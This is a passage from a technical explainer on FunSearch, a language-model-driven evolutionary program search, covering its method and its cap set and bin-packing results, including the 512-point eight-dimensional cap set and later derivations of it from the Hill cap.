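# FunSearch's cap set and bin-packing discoveries

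## Cap sets, bin packing and the idea of searching for programs

FunSearch is a computer system that searches for solutions to problems in mathematics and computer science. A language model trained on code writes short programs, separate software runs and scores them, and the better programs go back to the model to build on. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented the system in *Nature* on 14 December. Ten of its twelve authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper reported a 512-point cap set (roughly, a set of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496, and a new lower bound of 2.2202 on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension. It also reported rules for packing items into bins. On the data tested, these rules used fewer bins than the two standard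 rules.

In *FunSearch*, the company's announcement of the same day, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) called this the first time a large language model had made a new discovery on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had made much the same claim in the abstract of the manuscript that *Nature* accepted, but in the published abstract they claim only that such discoveries are possible.

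The language model's share of the credit for FunSearch's discoveries is open to dispute. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the model (Codey, a Google model for writing code) the "creative core" of FunSearch. In the same paper, they write that, in their view, the model makes little use of context about the problem and is better seen as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Other parts of the system also shaped the results. People wrote the skeleton, the fixed part of the program, and left the model a single function to fill in. An evaluator, the code that runs each program and scores its output, discarded invalid programs. The search went through about a million programs, and an evolutionary procedure chose which of them the model would see next. Any of these parts could have contributed to a discovery, and the finished program alone isn't enough to determine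 which of them mattered.

### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. The points are vectors of length *n* whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, and a line may run off one edge of the grid and come back in at the opposite edge. Equivalently, no three distinct vectors in the set sum to the zero vector when added entry by entry modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three vectors sum to zero exactly when their entries in each position are all equal or all different.

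In two dimensions, the nine vectors form a 3 × 3 grid. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a cap set because no three of them sum to (0,0). The four possible sums are (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1). Adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, (2,2) forms a line with (0,0) and (1,1), and (0,2) forms one with (0,0) and (0,1).

A cap set in this grid can have at most four points. Suppose one had five. Each of the grid's three parallel rows can contain at most two of them, so the rows must contain two, two and one. Call the single point *p*. Four lines pass through *p*, and one of them is its row, which contains none of the other four points. Those four points therefore lie on the remaining three lines, so two of them must be on the same line. Together with *p*, they make three in a line, which a cap set can't contain.

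Many people know the four-dimensional case as the card game SET. As Gijswijt (2019) explains, each of its 81 cards has a color, a shape, a number and a shading, with three possible values for each, so a card is a vector of length four. Players look for three cards that sum to zero. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple, and the largest has 20 cards. Giuseppe Pellegrino proved this in 1971, three years before the game was invented.

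| Dimension | Vectors in the grid | Largest cap set known before FunSearch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | maximum |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | maximum |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | maximum |
| 4 | 81 | 20 | maximum |
| 5 | 243 | 45 | maximum |
| 6 | 729 | 112 | maximum |
| 7 | 2,187 | 236 | true maximum unknown |
| 8 | 6,561 | 496 | true maximum unknown |

The maximum size of a cap set is known exactly only up to dimension 6, and Ohio State University (2025) still listed all higher values as unknown in April 2025. For dimension 7, Thackeray (2022) proved in *The cap set problem* that no cap set of 289 points exists, which leaves the maximum between 236 and 288.

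A computer can't try all the possibilities. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space in dimension 8 at around $3^{1600}$, a number with more than 760 digits. Earlier searches covered only cap sets of some convenient form, such as those built from smaller cap sets, but the largest cap set may not have that form.

### The growth rate

Write $c_n$ for the size of the largest cap set in dimension *n*. Mathematicians care less about any single $c_n$ than about how fast the sequence grows, and the cap set capacity *C* measures this:

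$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

For large *n*, the largest cap set has roughly $C^n$ points. Joining every vector of a cap set in dimension *n* to every vector of a cap set in dimension *m* gives a cap set in dimension *n* + *m*, so $c_{n+m} \ge c_n c_m$. As Lu (2026) recalls in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, it follows that the supremum of $c_n^{1/n}$ is also its limit.

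It also follows that every cap set gives a lower bound on *C*. The 20 SET cards give $20^{1/4}$, or about 2.1147. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that for any cap set there is another, in some higher dimension, with a strictly better rate, so no cap set gives the exact value of *C*.

The crude limits on *C* are 2 and 3. The vectors that contain no 2 always form a cap set, and there are $2^n$ of them, while the whole grid has only $3^n$ points. For decades nobody knew whether *C* was equal to 3. Ellenberg and Gijswijt (2016), in *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression*, settled this with a proof of about two pages, which shows that *C* is at most 2.756. (The first of them, Jordan Ellenberg, is also one of the FunSearch authors.)

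Their argument turns a question about points into a count of monomials, that is, products of powers of the variables $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. They show that a cap set can have at most three times as many points as there are monomials with every exponent at most 2 and total degree at most 2*n*/3. There are $3^n$ monomials with exponents at most 2, and their average degree is *n*, so those with a degree below two thirds of the average make up a share that shrinks exponentially. For any *t* between 0 and 1 their number is at most

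$$\left((1+t+t^2)\,t^{-2/3}\right)^n,$$

and the best choice, *t* ≈ 0.593, brings the expression in the brackets down to 2.7551, which rounds up to the published figure. Lu still cites this as the upper bound in a preprint of November 2026. From below, the best value before FunSearch was 2.2180. The gap is wide, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that mathematicians have no consensus about where in it the answer lies.

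### Online bin packing

The second problem comes from computer science and is far more practical. Items of various sizes have to go into bins of one fixed size, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The items might be computing jobs and the bins machines in a data center. In the online version the items arrive one at a time, and each needs a place at once, before anyone knows what comes next. (In the offline version the whole list is available from the start.)

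Two simple rules are the most common in practice. First fit puts the item into the first bin that has room for it. Best fit puts it into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Both open a new bin if no open bin has room. Theorists have designed rules with strong worst-case guarantees, but according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, these often perform poorly on ordinary data.

Suppose the bins have size 10 and the items are 6, 7, 3 and 4, in that order. The 6 goes in the first bin, and the 7 doesn't fit beside it, so it goes in a second. The 3 fits in either. First fit puts it with the 6, which leaves 1 unit of room in the first bin and 3 in the second, so the 4 needs a third bin. Best fit puts the 3 with the 7, which fills the second bin and leaves exactly enough room for the 4 in the first, so it needs only two bins.

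Best fit can also fail. If the items arrive in the order 6, 5, 3, 4, 2, it puts the 3 with the 6, because that bin has less room than the one with the 5, and ends up using three bins. Putting the 3 with the 5 would have allowed a packing in two, but choosing that placement for this reason requires knowing that the 4 and the 2 are coming. Online rules must place each item without this information, so the practical question is which placements work well on average for the kinds of items that usually arrive. A cleverer rule could improve on best fit by this measure.

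Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare rules by their percentage of excess bins, which measures how far the number of bins a rule uses exceeds a computed lower bound for the best offline packing. The simplest such bound is the total size of the items divided by the size of a bin. The paper uses a bound called L2, which also accounts for large items that can't share a bin. In the first example the items add up to 20, so at least two bins are necessary. Best fit has an excess of 0% and first fit an excess of 50%. Online rules generally can't achieve zero excess, so a positive score doesn't by itself mean that a rule made avoidable mistakes.

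### Easy to evaluate, hard to solve

In both problems, a proposed answer is easy to check even though a good one is hard to find. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector completes a line with them. To check a proposed cap set of 500 vectors, a computer can go through the roughly 125,000 pairs and confirm that the third vector is never in the set. This takes moments, and the size of the set is then a reliable score. For a packing, the computer checks that no bin overflows and counts the bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe such problems as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". FunSearch depends on easy evaluation to filter out the plausible nonsense that language models often produce.

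The check confirms that a cap set is valid and measures its size, but it does not rule out a larger one, so this kind of search can raise the lower bound on *C* but cannot lower the upper bound. A valid cap set of record size is a permanent mathematical fact however it was found, whereas a packing rule with a low excess has done well on the test items but may not do well on others.

### Solutions and programs that generate them

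Most computer searches look for the solution itself, which for cap sets is a list of vectors. FunSearch looks for a program that produces the list. For example, the vectors that contain no 2 form a cap set, which has 256 vectors in dimension 8 and more than a million in dimension 20. One line of code that keeps only vectors without a 2 generates either list, and it is the same length in both cases. A search through lists has to get every entry right separately, and the work grows with the size of the list.

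A search through short programs can find only the solutions that short programs generate. Most large sets of vectors have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than large sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues hypothesize that this seldom matters, because most problems people care about are highly structured and structured solutions can be described by concise programs. They describe FunSearch as loosely searching for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Their example is the set behind the 2.2202 bound. It consists of 237,984 vectors of 24 entries each, about 5.7 million digits when written out, but the program that generates it has only a few lines.

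The example shows that a short program can produce a very good solution to this problem. It can't show that the best solutions generally have short programs, because a search that favors short programs would have missed any better solution without structure. The FunSearch paper presents the idea as a hypothesis, and it seems right to leave it as one.

Another advantage of short programs is that people can read them. Fawzi and Romera Paredes quote Ellenberg, who called the solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers" and said that he learned something from studying them. Ellenberg collaborated on the project, but readers can test his claim against the code.

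In bin packing, by contrast, the solution is the program itself, a rule for placing items, because you can't list the placements before the items arrive.

### Evolving programs

The method for finding such programs, evolutionary search, is older than language models. It starts with a collection of candidate solutions, called the population, and scores each one. It then picks mostly high scorers as parents, makes new candidates by altering one parent (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover), scores those, and repeats the process many times. Nobody has to know in advance what a good solution looks like, as long as a computer can score the candidates. The usual danger is that the population drifts toward one mediocre design that no small change improves, so practitioners try to keep the candidates varied.

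Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are computer programs. A mutation might replace a plus sign with a minus sign, and a crossover might move an expression from one program into another. A person has to choose the permitted changes for each problem, and choosing well takes knowledge of what a solution might look like. The technique had produced bin-packing rules before FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite work from the 2000s in which evolved rules matched first fit and best fit on generated test data, and later work in which rules with a memory of earlier items beat best fit.

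FunSearch keeps the cycle but replaces the hand-designed mutations with a language model. Older systems edited programs at random, whereas the model receives two earlier programs and writes a new one, using patterns it learned from human code in training. The FunSearch paper describes the method as a form of genetic programming with a language model as its mutation and crossover operator.

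## How FunSearch works, step by step

FunSearch repeatedly writes, scores and selects programs until someone stops it, and it stores the programs that work in a program database. The small cap set program below illustrates each stage. It is an invented example, because the programs FunSearch found are much harder to check by hand.

### The specification

A run starts from a specification, a short Python file that a person writes. In the cap set specification of Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the function `evaluate` checks that a set of vectors is a cap set and returns its size as the score. The skeleton, `solve`, uses the priority function to assign a number to every vector in the grid and sorts the vectors from highest to lowest. It then adds each vector in turn unless it completes a line with two vectors already in the set. FunSearch rewrites only the priority function, which initially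 returns 0 for every vector.

If the priority function is constant, all vectors tie and the result depends only on the order of the list. If the vectors begin in counting order, the skeleton works backward from (2, 2, …, 2) and ends up with all the vectors that contain no 0. It skips any vector that contains 0s because changing them all to 1s gives one earlier vector, changing them all to 2s gives another, and the three vectors lie on a line. In dimension 8 this leaves 256 vectors, just over half the old record of 496.

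Now suppose the language model writes this:

```python
def priority(element, n):
    if (element[0]**2 + element[1]**2 - element[2]) % 3 == 0:
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The function gives higher priority to vectors whose third entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3. Nine vectors in dimension 3 meet this condition, among them (1,0,1) and (1,1,2), and they form a cap set because no three of them lie on a line. Along any line, the first entry goes up by a fixed step *a* and the second by a fixed step *b*, and the three third entries sum to 0 modulo 3. If all three vectors met the condition, their third entries would sum to 2(*a*² + *b*²). Squares are 0 or 1 modulo 3, so this sum is 0 only if *a* and *b* are both 0, which would make the three vectors identical.

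The skeleton therefore takes all nine vectors, which is the maximum in dimension 3 and one more than it gets with the starting function. In dimension 8, the new function gives 288 vectors, because the skeleton combines each of the nine with the 32 ways of filling the other five entries with 1s and 2s.

The skeleton can build any cap set, or a larger one that contains it, if the priority function returns 1 for the set's members and 0 for everything else. It never builds an invalid set, so any priority function that runs to the end gets a score.

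The specification for online bin packing has the same structure. For each new item, the skeleton finds the bins with room, calls the priority function to give each a number, and puts the item in the bin with the highest number. The starting function returns minus the space that would remain in the bin. This is best fit, a good human rule, whereas cap set runs start without one. The score is minus the number of bins used, so higher is better in both problems.

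### The prompt

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call their way of building prompts "best-shot prompting", because it shows the model some of the best programs so far. The database picks two programs, sorts them by score and renames their priority functions. The lower-scoring function becomes `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`. After them comes the header of a function named `priority_v2`, which has no body. In outline, the prompt looks like this:

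```python
# a title line and two imports

def priority_v0(element, n):
    # one-line description of the function
    # body of the weaker program

def priority_v1(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    # body of the stronger program

def priority_v2(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The labels take the place of an instruction because a language model continues the text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a series of improved versions is another improved version. Showing two programs also lets the model combine ideas from both. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, two programs worked better than one, and more than two added little.

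The database initially holds only the starting function, so the first prompt contains `priority_v0` and an empty `priority_v1`. The example program could be the model's answer to that prompt.

The database leaves the skeleton and the `evaluate` function out of the prompt, so the prompt doesn't show how the system will use the numbers that the model's function returns. The prompt also omits the definition of a cap set, the scores of the two programs, the best known result and any failed attempts. The model's weights stay fixed throughout the run and it keeps no memory of earlier prompts, so any progress has to come through the programs in the database.

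A few words about the problem remain. The title line mentions large cap sets, an imported library has "capset" in its name, and the one-line description says that the function ranks elements for adding to the cap set. A model trained on papers about cap sets could recognize the problem from these words. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that such context matters much, but no experiment in their supplement tests this by removing the words.

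For other problems, the person who writes the specification can give the model more help, such as longer descriptions or ready-made functions to call.

### Running and scoring a sample

The model writes four samples for each prompt, and they usually differ because it picks each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities. Before each pick, it excludes the least likely options, which together make up about 5% of the total probability.

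Each sample goes to an evaluator, which inserts it into the specification in place of the old priority function. Language models often keep writing after a function is complete, so the published code first cuts off everything after the function. If the text isn't valid Python, the code deletes lines from the end until the rest is valid. This can rescue a sample that breaks off mid-line.

The evaluator then runs the whole program in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks internet access, limits memory, and stops any program that takes too long, since some would otherwise run forever. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set the limits separately for each problem. Besides cap sets and bin packing, the table includes admissible sets, which prescribe how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

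| Problem | Starting function | Score | Time limit per input | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | constant | number of vectors | 30 seconds | 2 GB |
| Admissible sets | constant | number of vectors | 120 seconds | 5 GB |
| Online bin packing | best fit | minus the number of bins | 300 seconds | 5 GB |

An input is one test case. For cap sets it is a dimension, and for bin packing it is a list of items to pack. A sample gets no score for an input if it crashes, exceeds a limit or produces an invalid answer. The evaluator also gives no score to a sample that calls one of the earlier versions from its prompt, because those functions don't exist in the new program. A sample that earns a score on at least one input goes into the database, and the evaluator discards the rest.

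Suppose the inputs are dimensions 3 to 8. The starting function scores 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, and the example program scores 9, 18, 36, 72, 144 and 288. The database stores the example program with its list of scores on the island that supplied the prompt.

### Clusters and the selection formula

Programs on the same island with identical lists of scores form a cluster. Many samples differ from an earlier program only in variable names or in steps that have no effect, so they go into its cluster. The database draws a cluster first, then a program within it, so a thousand near-copies of one idea don't crowd out a different idea that has produced only one program.

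If cluster *i* has score $s_i$, the database draws it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod 30{,}000}{30{,}000}\right),$$

where *n* is the number of programs stored on the island so far. The quantity *T*, called the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favors high scores. It falls in a straight line from 0.1 almost to zero over 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1 and starts again.

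A cluster that scores *d* points higher than another is $e^{d/T}$ times as likely to be chosen, whatever their actual scores. At *T* = 0.1, a one-point lead makes a cluster $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. The example program scores 32 points higher than the starting function in dimension 8, so the factor is about $10^{139}$ and, in practice, the starting function will never appear in a prompt on that island again.

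This calculation depends on how the raw scores enter the formula. DeepMind's *program database* (2023), the code for this part of the system, uses them without rescaling. It scores each cluster by its result on the last input, here the size of the cap set in dimension 8. The paper instead gives the mean over all inputs as an example of how to combine the scores. With the mean, one extra vector in one of six dimensions would raise the cluster's score by only a sixth of a point, and the factor in the odds would drop from 22,000 to about 5.

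With the rule in the code, an island working on cap sets comes close to hill climbing, which means always building on the best solution so far. The code draws the two clusters for a prompt independently, so it can draw the same cluster twice, and it almost always does when one cluster alone has the top score. The "improved version" in the prompt then has the same score as the program before it. Just after a breakthrough, when the leading cluster contains a single program, the prompt shows that program twice. Prompts can vary more when several clusters share the top score in dimension 8 but differ in lower dimensions, because each of them is then equally likely to be drawn.

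The falling temperature makes little difference to cap sets, because the draw already strongly favors higher-scoring programs at 0.1. It matters more when scores differ by fractions of a point. Suppose a bin-packing score is the average over 20 lists of items, and one rule uses one fewer bin than its rival on one list, which gives it a lead of 0.05 points. At a temperature of 0.1, it is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as its rival. After 27,000 programs, the temperature is down to 0.01 and the factor is about 150. Draws from the island are therefore spread across many rules of similar quality at first and later concentrate on the best.

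Within a cluster the database prefers shorter programs. In DeepMind's code, a program with *L* characters gets a weight of

$$e^{-(L - L_{\min})/L_{\max}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. A program of 300 characters is then about 1.6 times as likely to come up as one of 600, if these are the two extremes. The factor can never exceed *e*, or about 2.7. This is a mild preference compared with the one for high scores, though it applies to every draw and could add up over many generations. (The formula printed in the paper's Methods section has a slip in it. It divides by a negative number, and taken literally it would favor longer programs. The code does what the paper describes in words.)

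### Islands

An evolutionary search can easily get stuck on a mediocre design if it always builds on its leading program. To counter this, FunSearch keeps ten populations of programs, called islands. Each island starts with a copy of the same initial program and develops separately, because each prompt contains programs from only one island and the resulting samples return to that island.

Every four hours, the database deletes all the programs on the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each of these islands with a single program, copied from the best on a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to small experiments running in parallel. The resets end the experiments that are going badly and let the promising ones run longer.

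The drawback of this variety is that half of the samples go to islands that the next reset will wipe, because the database chooses an island for each prompt with equal probability. Without the resets, good programs could not spread from one island to another.

Even with resets, a successful program spreads slowly. If one island has the best program, each of the five empty islands has a one in five chance of receiving it, so on average one does. If nothing better turns up, the number of islands with that program or its descendants roughly doubles at each reset, reaching all ten after about four resets, or 16 hours. Meanwhile, programs on the other islands continue to evolve separately, and one may overtake the leader.

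### Hardware and the choice of a fast model

The full system spreads this work over many machines. Samplers fetch prompts from the database and run the language model on specialized chips. Evaluators run the resulting programs on ordinary processors, which are much cheaper. In their main text, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report typically using 15 samplers and 150 evaluators, but the supplement's table of settings lists 15 and 140. Five servers are enough for either number, since each can run 32 evaluators at once.

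The machines don't wait for each other, so a sampler can request a new prompt while evaluators are still working on its last four samples. This matters because testing a program can take minutes on some problems, and a single evaluator would hold up the whole search.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that two million samples would take two days on similar hardware with StarCoder, another language model for code, which gives an idea of the pace. That is about 12 samples a second, so each sampler produces a batch of four roughly every five seconds. With 150 evaluators, each sample can be tested for about 13 seconds on average. An island receives up to 17,000 samples between two resets, and a reset restarts its program count, so only an island that survives at least one reset can reach the end of the 30,000-program temperature cycle.

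The need for so many samples also explains the choice of language model. Codey belongs to Google's PaLM 2 family and was trained further on code, but not on the problems in the paper. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that they had to trade sample quality against speed and chose a fast model over a slower one with better output. This is reasonable because the evaluator keeps bad samples from harming the result, and each one uses only a few seconds of computing. A model that took ten times as long per sample would need to find ten times as many improvements per sample to keep up.

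It's unclear whether a stronger model could have done so. The supplement compares Codey with StarCoder and with random edits to the code, but not with a slower, more capable model.

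## The 512-point cap set in eight dimensions

### From 256 points to 512

In dimension 8, the skeleton stops once it has accepted or rejected all 6,561 vectors. Mathematicians call the result a complete cap set because adding any other vector would create a line.

A complete cap set can still be a small one. The constant starting function leads to only 256 points, the vectors made of just two of the three symbols. (The full code in the supplement of Romera-Paredes and colleagues breaks ties in the opposite order from the version in their main text, so it ends up with 0s and 1s instead of 1s and 2s, but the number is the same.)

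A seemingly cleverer greedy method does no better. Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025), in *Greedy capsets*, started with the whole grid and repeatedly removed the point with the most remaining lines through it, until no lines were left. They always ended with $2^n$ points in dimension $n$, which is again 256 in dimension 8.

The order in which the skeleton considers the vectors therefore matters a great deal, but a good order can be simple. In *Wiskundige ontdekkingen door Large Language Models*, Gijswijt (2024) gives a one-line priority function that leads to the maximum of 20 cards in the four-dimensional case, the card game SET. In dimension 8, FunSearch had to improve from 256 to beyond the old record of 496, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

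### What the priority function rewards

The function behind the 512 points is a little over 30 lines long. The eight entries of a vector can be pictured around a clock face, numbered 0 to 7 as in Python, with entry 0 at the top and entry 4 at the bottom. Reflection across the vertical line through entries 0 and 4 pairs entry 1 with entry 7, entry 2 with entry 6, and entry 3 with entry 5. The function checks whether the entries in a pair are equal. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call such a match a "reflection".

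A vector without zeros gets a large bonus, and every match multiplies its score. Matches in the first two pairs count twice. Working through the code by hand gives these scores for the 256 vectors without zeros:

| Matching pairs | Vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 32 | 564.75 |
| 1–7 and 2–6 | 32 | 382.5 |
| 3–5 and one other | 64 | 255 |
| 1–7 only, or 2–6 only | 64 | 174 |
| 3–5 only | 32 | 116 |
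| none | 32 | 80 |

For vectors with zeros, the function multiplies the score by a different factor at each zero. The product of these factors is 16 for a vector with four or five zeros, and 8 or less for any other number of zeros. Matches in the first two pairs now mostly lower the score. By the same hand calculation, no vector with a zero scores more than 192.

The skeleton first adds all 128 zero-free vectors that have at least two matches, which it can do because vectors of 1s and 2s never form a line among themselves. Next come the 16 vectors with four nonzero entries followed by four zeros, which score exactly 192. These exclude the other 128 zero-free vectors. For example, (1,1,1,1,1,2,2,2) has no matches. Swapping the 1s and 2s in its last four entries gives (1,1,1,1,2,1,1,1), which has three matches and is already in the set. Both vectors lie on a line with (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0), so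 the skeleton must reject (1,1,1,1,1,2,2,2). The same argument excludes every zero-free vector with fewer than two matches, because each mirrored pair has one entry in each half, so the swap reverses whether its entries match.

The priority function sets the order in which the skeleton considers vectors, and the skeleton's line check determines which ones enter the cap set. A zero-free vector that scores 174 therefore stays out, while some vectors that score only 71 get in later. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found it surprising that the function works so well, since its scores don't depend on which vectors are already in the set. They also tried functions whose scores could depend on the current set, but got no better results.

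### How people turned the program into a description

Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked at the 512 vectors in the order the skeleton had picked them. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. (The number of nonzero entries is the *weight* of a vector, so these are weights 8, 4 and 5.) A cap set has no inherent order, and this pattern would have been harder to spot in a shuffled list.

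The set contained exactly half of all zero-free vectors, and the next puzzle was which half. They went back to the code, saw the three equality checks, and found that the half in question was the vectors with at least two matches. Counting matches also helped with the rest of the set, but there it wasn't enough. They found the other conditions by studying the vectors themselves. The result is an explicit construction in four parts:

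| Weight | Where the zeros may be | Further condition | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no zeros | at least two matches | 128 |
| 4 | 8 arrangements | none | 8 × 16 = 128 |
| 4 | 16 other arrangements | exactly one match | 16 × 8 = 128 |
| 5 | 8 arrangements | at most one match, and no equal nonzero entries in pairs 1–7 and 2–6 | 8 × 16 = 128 |

Two zeros in a mirrored pair count as a match here. Unlike the program, this construction needs no line check because it lists the members of the set directly. Anyone can test whether a given vector belongs to the set.

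FunSearch found the priority function that, combined with the skeleton, produced the set, and people found the explicit construction. The idea of counting matches came from the code, but the 32 arrangements of zeros appear nowhere in it, and the construction lists them with no explanation of why they work. Gijswijt notes that the function accepts any dimension but gives no good cap sets in dimensions 9 to 12. Whatever it captures is largely specific to dimension 8.

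### The Hill cap and the old record

Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that their construction looked "strikingly similar" to the Hill cap, the 112-point cap set that is the largest possible in dimension 6. In *Large caps in small spaces*, Edel and Bierbrauer describe the Hill cap as the 32 vectors that have no zeros and an even number of 2s, together with 80 vectors that have exactly three nonzero entries, in one of ten permitted sets of positions.

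The 512-point cap set and the Hill cap both contain half of the zero-free vectors, along with vectors in which half of the entries are nonzero, in positions from a fixed list. The 512-point set also includes the 128 vectors of weight 5, which have no counterpart in the Hill cap.

To compare the two sets side by side, Romera-Paredes and colleagues also described the Hill cap in terms of mirrored pairs, with "one or three matches" as the rule for the zero-free vectors. This is the same as requiring an even number of 2s, because a matching pair contains either no 2s or two, and a mismatched pair contains exactly one. The rule would select the same vectors however the six entries were paired, so the mirroring isn't really a feature of the Hill cap, and the comparison makes the two sets look more alike in this respect than they are.

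The old record of 496 also derives from the Hill cap, through projective geometry, where a vector and its double (the same vector with 1s and 2s swapped) count as one point. *Large caps in projective Galois spaces* (Bierbrauer and Edel, 2010) explains that replacing each point of a projective cap with its two vectors gives a cap set twice the size. The Hill cap has 56 projective points, which give 112 vectors. In the projective space corresponding to dimension 8, the best known cap had 248 points, which give 496 vectors.

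FunSearch's set has the same form. Swapping 1s and 2s throughout a vector changes none of the conditions in the table above, so the 512 vectors consist of 256 such pairs and correspond to a projective cap of 256 points, eight more than the 248 that Bierbrauer and Edel list. A search restricted to doubled projective caps would therefore not have excluded this set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues stress that FunSearch searched the full space, and they are right that earlier methods in general imposed restrictions that might exclude the best sets.

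### A derivation from the Hill cap

Nearly three years after the similarity to the Hill cap was noticed, Holden (2026) showed in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, a preprint of 8 November, that the 512-point set is an enlarged Hill cap. He calls the method a reflection lift.

The 112 vectors of the Hill cap fall into nine groups according to their last two entries. Sixteen vectors end in (0,0), and 12 have each of the other eight endings. Swapping 1s and 2s in an ending leaves its set of beginnings (the first four entries) unchanged. For example, the endings (1,0) and (2,0) have the same 12 beginnings. The eight endings therefore form four pairs, each with its own list of 12 beginnings.

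Now replace the endings of length two with endings of length four, which brings the total length to eight. The 16 beginnings that belonged to (0,0) go with each of the eight new endings that have exactly one nonzero entry. The 12 beginnings of the first pair go with each of the eight new endings whose only zero is in first place, those of the second pair with the eight whose only zero is in second place, and so on for the third and fourth. This gives

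$$8 \times 16 + 4 \times 8 \times 12 = 512$$

vectors.

No three of these vectors form a line. If three did, their endings would sum to zero, which can happen in only three ways. In the first, all three endings are identical, so the beginnings would form a line within a single list. That is impossible because each list is a cap set. In the second, one ending has a single nonzero entry, and the other two have their only zero in the same place as each other. In the third, each ending has a single zero, in a different place from the others. In the last two cases, the Hill cap has three endings that sum to zero and go with the same lists of beginnings, so a line in the new set would produce a line in the Hill cap, which has none.

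Holden then checked by computer that this set is the same as FunSearch's, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, which turns lines into lines. His code applies the published rule to all 6,561 vectors and compares the result with his own set. The 512 points now have an independent confirmation and a proof short enough to check by hand. There was already little reason to doubt them, because *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) observes that a finite computation can settle whether they form a cap set.

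A mathematician could have built the 512-point set decades before FunSearch, since the Hill cap dates from 1973 and Holden describes the ideas behind his lift as classical. The record was still 496 when FunSearch found its set, so it seems that nobody did. Holden worked after that set was published, and it's much easier to find a construction once you know that the set exists. He also had help with exploration, code and the manuscript from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra.

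### Other dimensions

FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes in dimensions 3 to 7. It could have set a new record only in dimension 7, because the best known sizes in dimensions 3 to 6 are proven maxima.

The supplement also prints a separate priority function for dimension 9. It treats the nine entries as three groups of three and leads to a set of 1,082 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't say there whether this was a record, but it wasn't, because Bierbrauer and Edel already had a projective cap of 541 points from a computer search, which doubles to 1,082. Gijswijt also says the result equals the best known construction.

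Holden has since raised the figure for dimension 9 to 1,104 by applying his lift to the 236-point set in dimension 7. The new set consists of three parallel layers of 512, 80 and 512 points, and the two large layers are each a copy of FunSearch's set up to a change of coordinates. The program published for dimension 9 produces a smaller set.

People have also found larger cap sets in higher dimensions without starting from FunSearch's set. Holden's preprint constructs a cap set of 5,744 points in dimension 11 by substituting pieces of the Hill cap into the Hill cap. The previous record was 5,504. *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) gives 124,928 points in dimension 15, at least 4,096 more than the standard product and doubling constructions produce from earlier sets.

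In dimension 8, 512 was still the largest size in Holden's table of November 2026. *X-evolve* (2025), which presents another search method based on language models, reports the same sizes as FunSearch in every dimension from 3 to 8. This agreement doesn't show that 512 is the maximum, because two similar search methods may both miss larger cap sets. The known upper limits don't rule out larger sets either. A cap set in dimension 8 splits into three parallel layers of dimension 7, and by Thackeray's result each layer has at most 288 points, which gives a crude upper limit of 864.

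### The growth rate

A record in one dimension doesn't necessarily say anything new about the growth rate *C*. The 512-point set gives

$$512^{1/8} = 2^{9/8} \approx 2.181,$$

which is below the 2.196 that the Hill cap already gives with its 112 points in dimension 6, and further below the 2.2180 that was the best lower bound before FunSearch. An eight-dimensional cap set would have needed at least 586 points to beat that bound directly. FunSearch improved it by searching for admissible sets instead.

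## Admissible sets and the lower bound on cap set growth

The cap sets behind the best lower bounds on *C* are far too large for any search to handle vector by vector. The record before FunSearch came from a cap set in 56,232 dimensions whose size has 19,455 digits. Mathematicians build such sets from small, well-understood cap sets, using an admissible set to specify how to combine them.

### From small cap sets to large ones

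The simplest way to combine two cap sets is the product, which joins every vector of one to every vector of the other. As Tyrrell (2022) points out in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, a product never has a better growth rate than its better factor. To improve the rate, you have to take a union of several products that contains no line. Tyrrell credits this method to a 2004 paper by Yves Edel, who extended a 1994 construction by Robert Calderbank and Peter Fishburn.

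The method starts with three cap sets in dimension 6. The first, $A_0$, consists of the 12 vectors with a single nonzero entry. The second, $A_1$, is the 112-point Hill cap. The third, $A_2$, is a 112-point variant of the Hill cap that has the same 32 vectors without zeros, but its other 80 vectors have their nonzero entries in the ten sets of three positions that the Hill cap leaves out.

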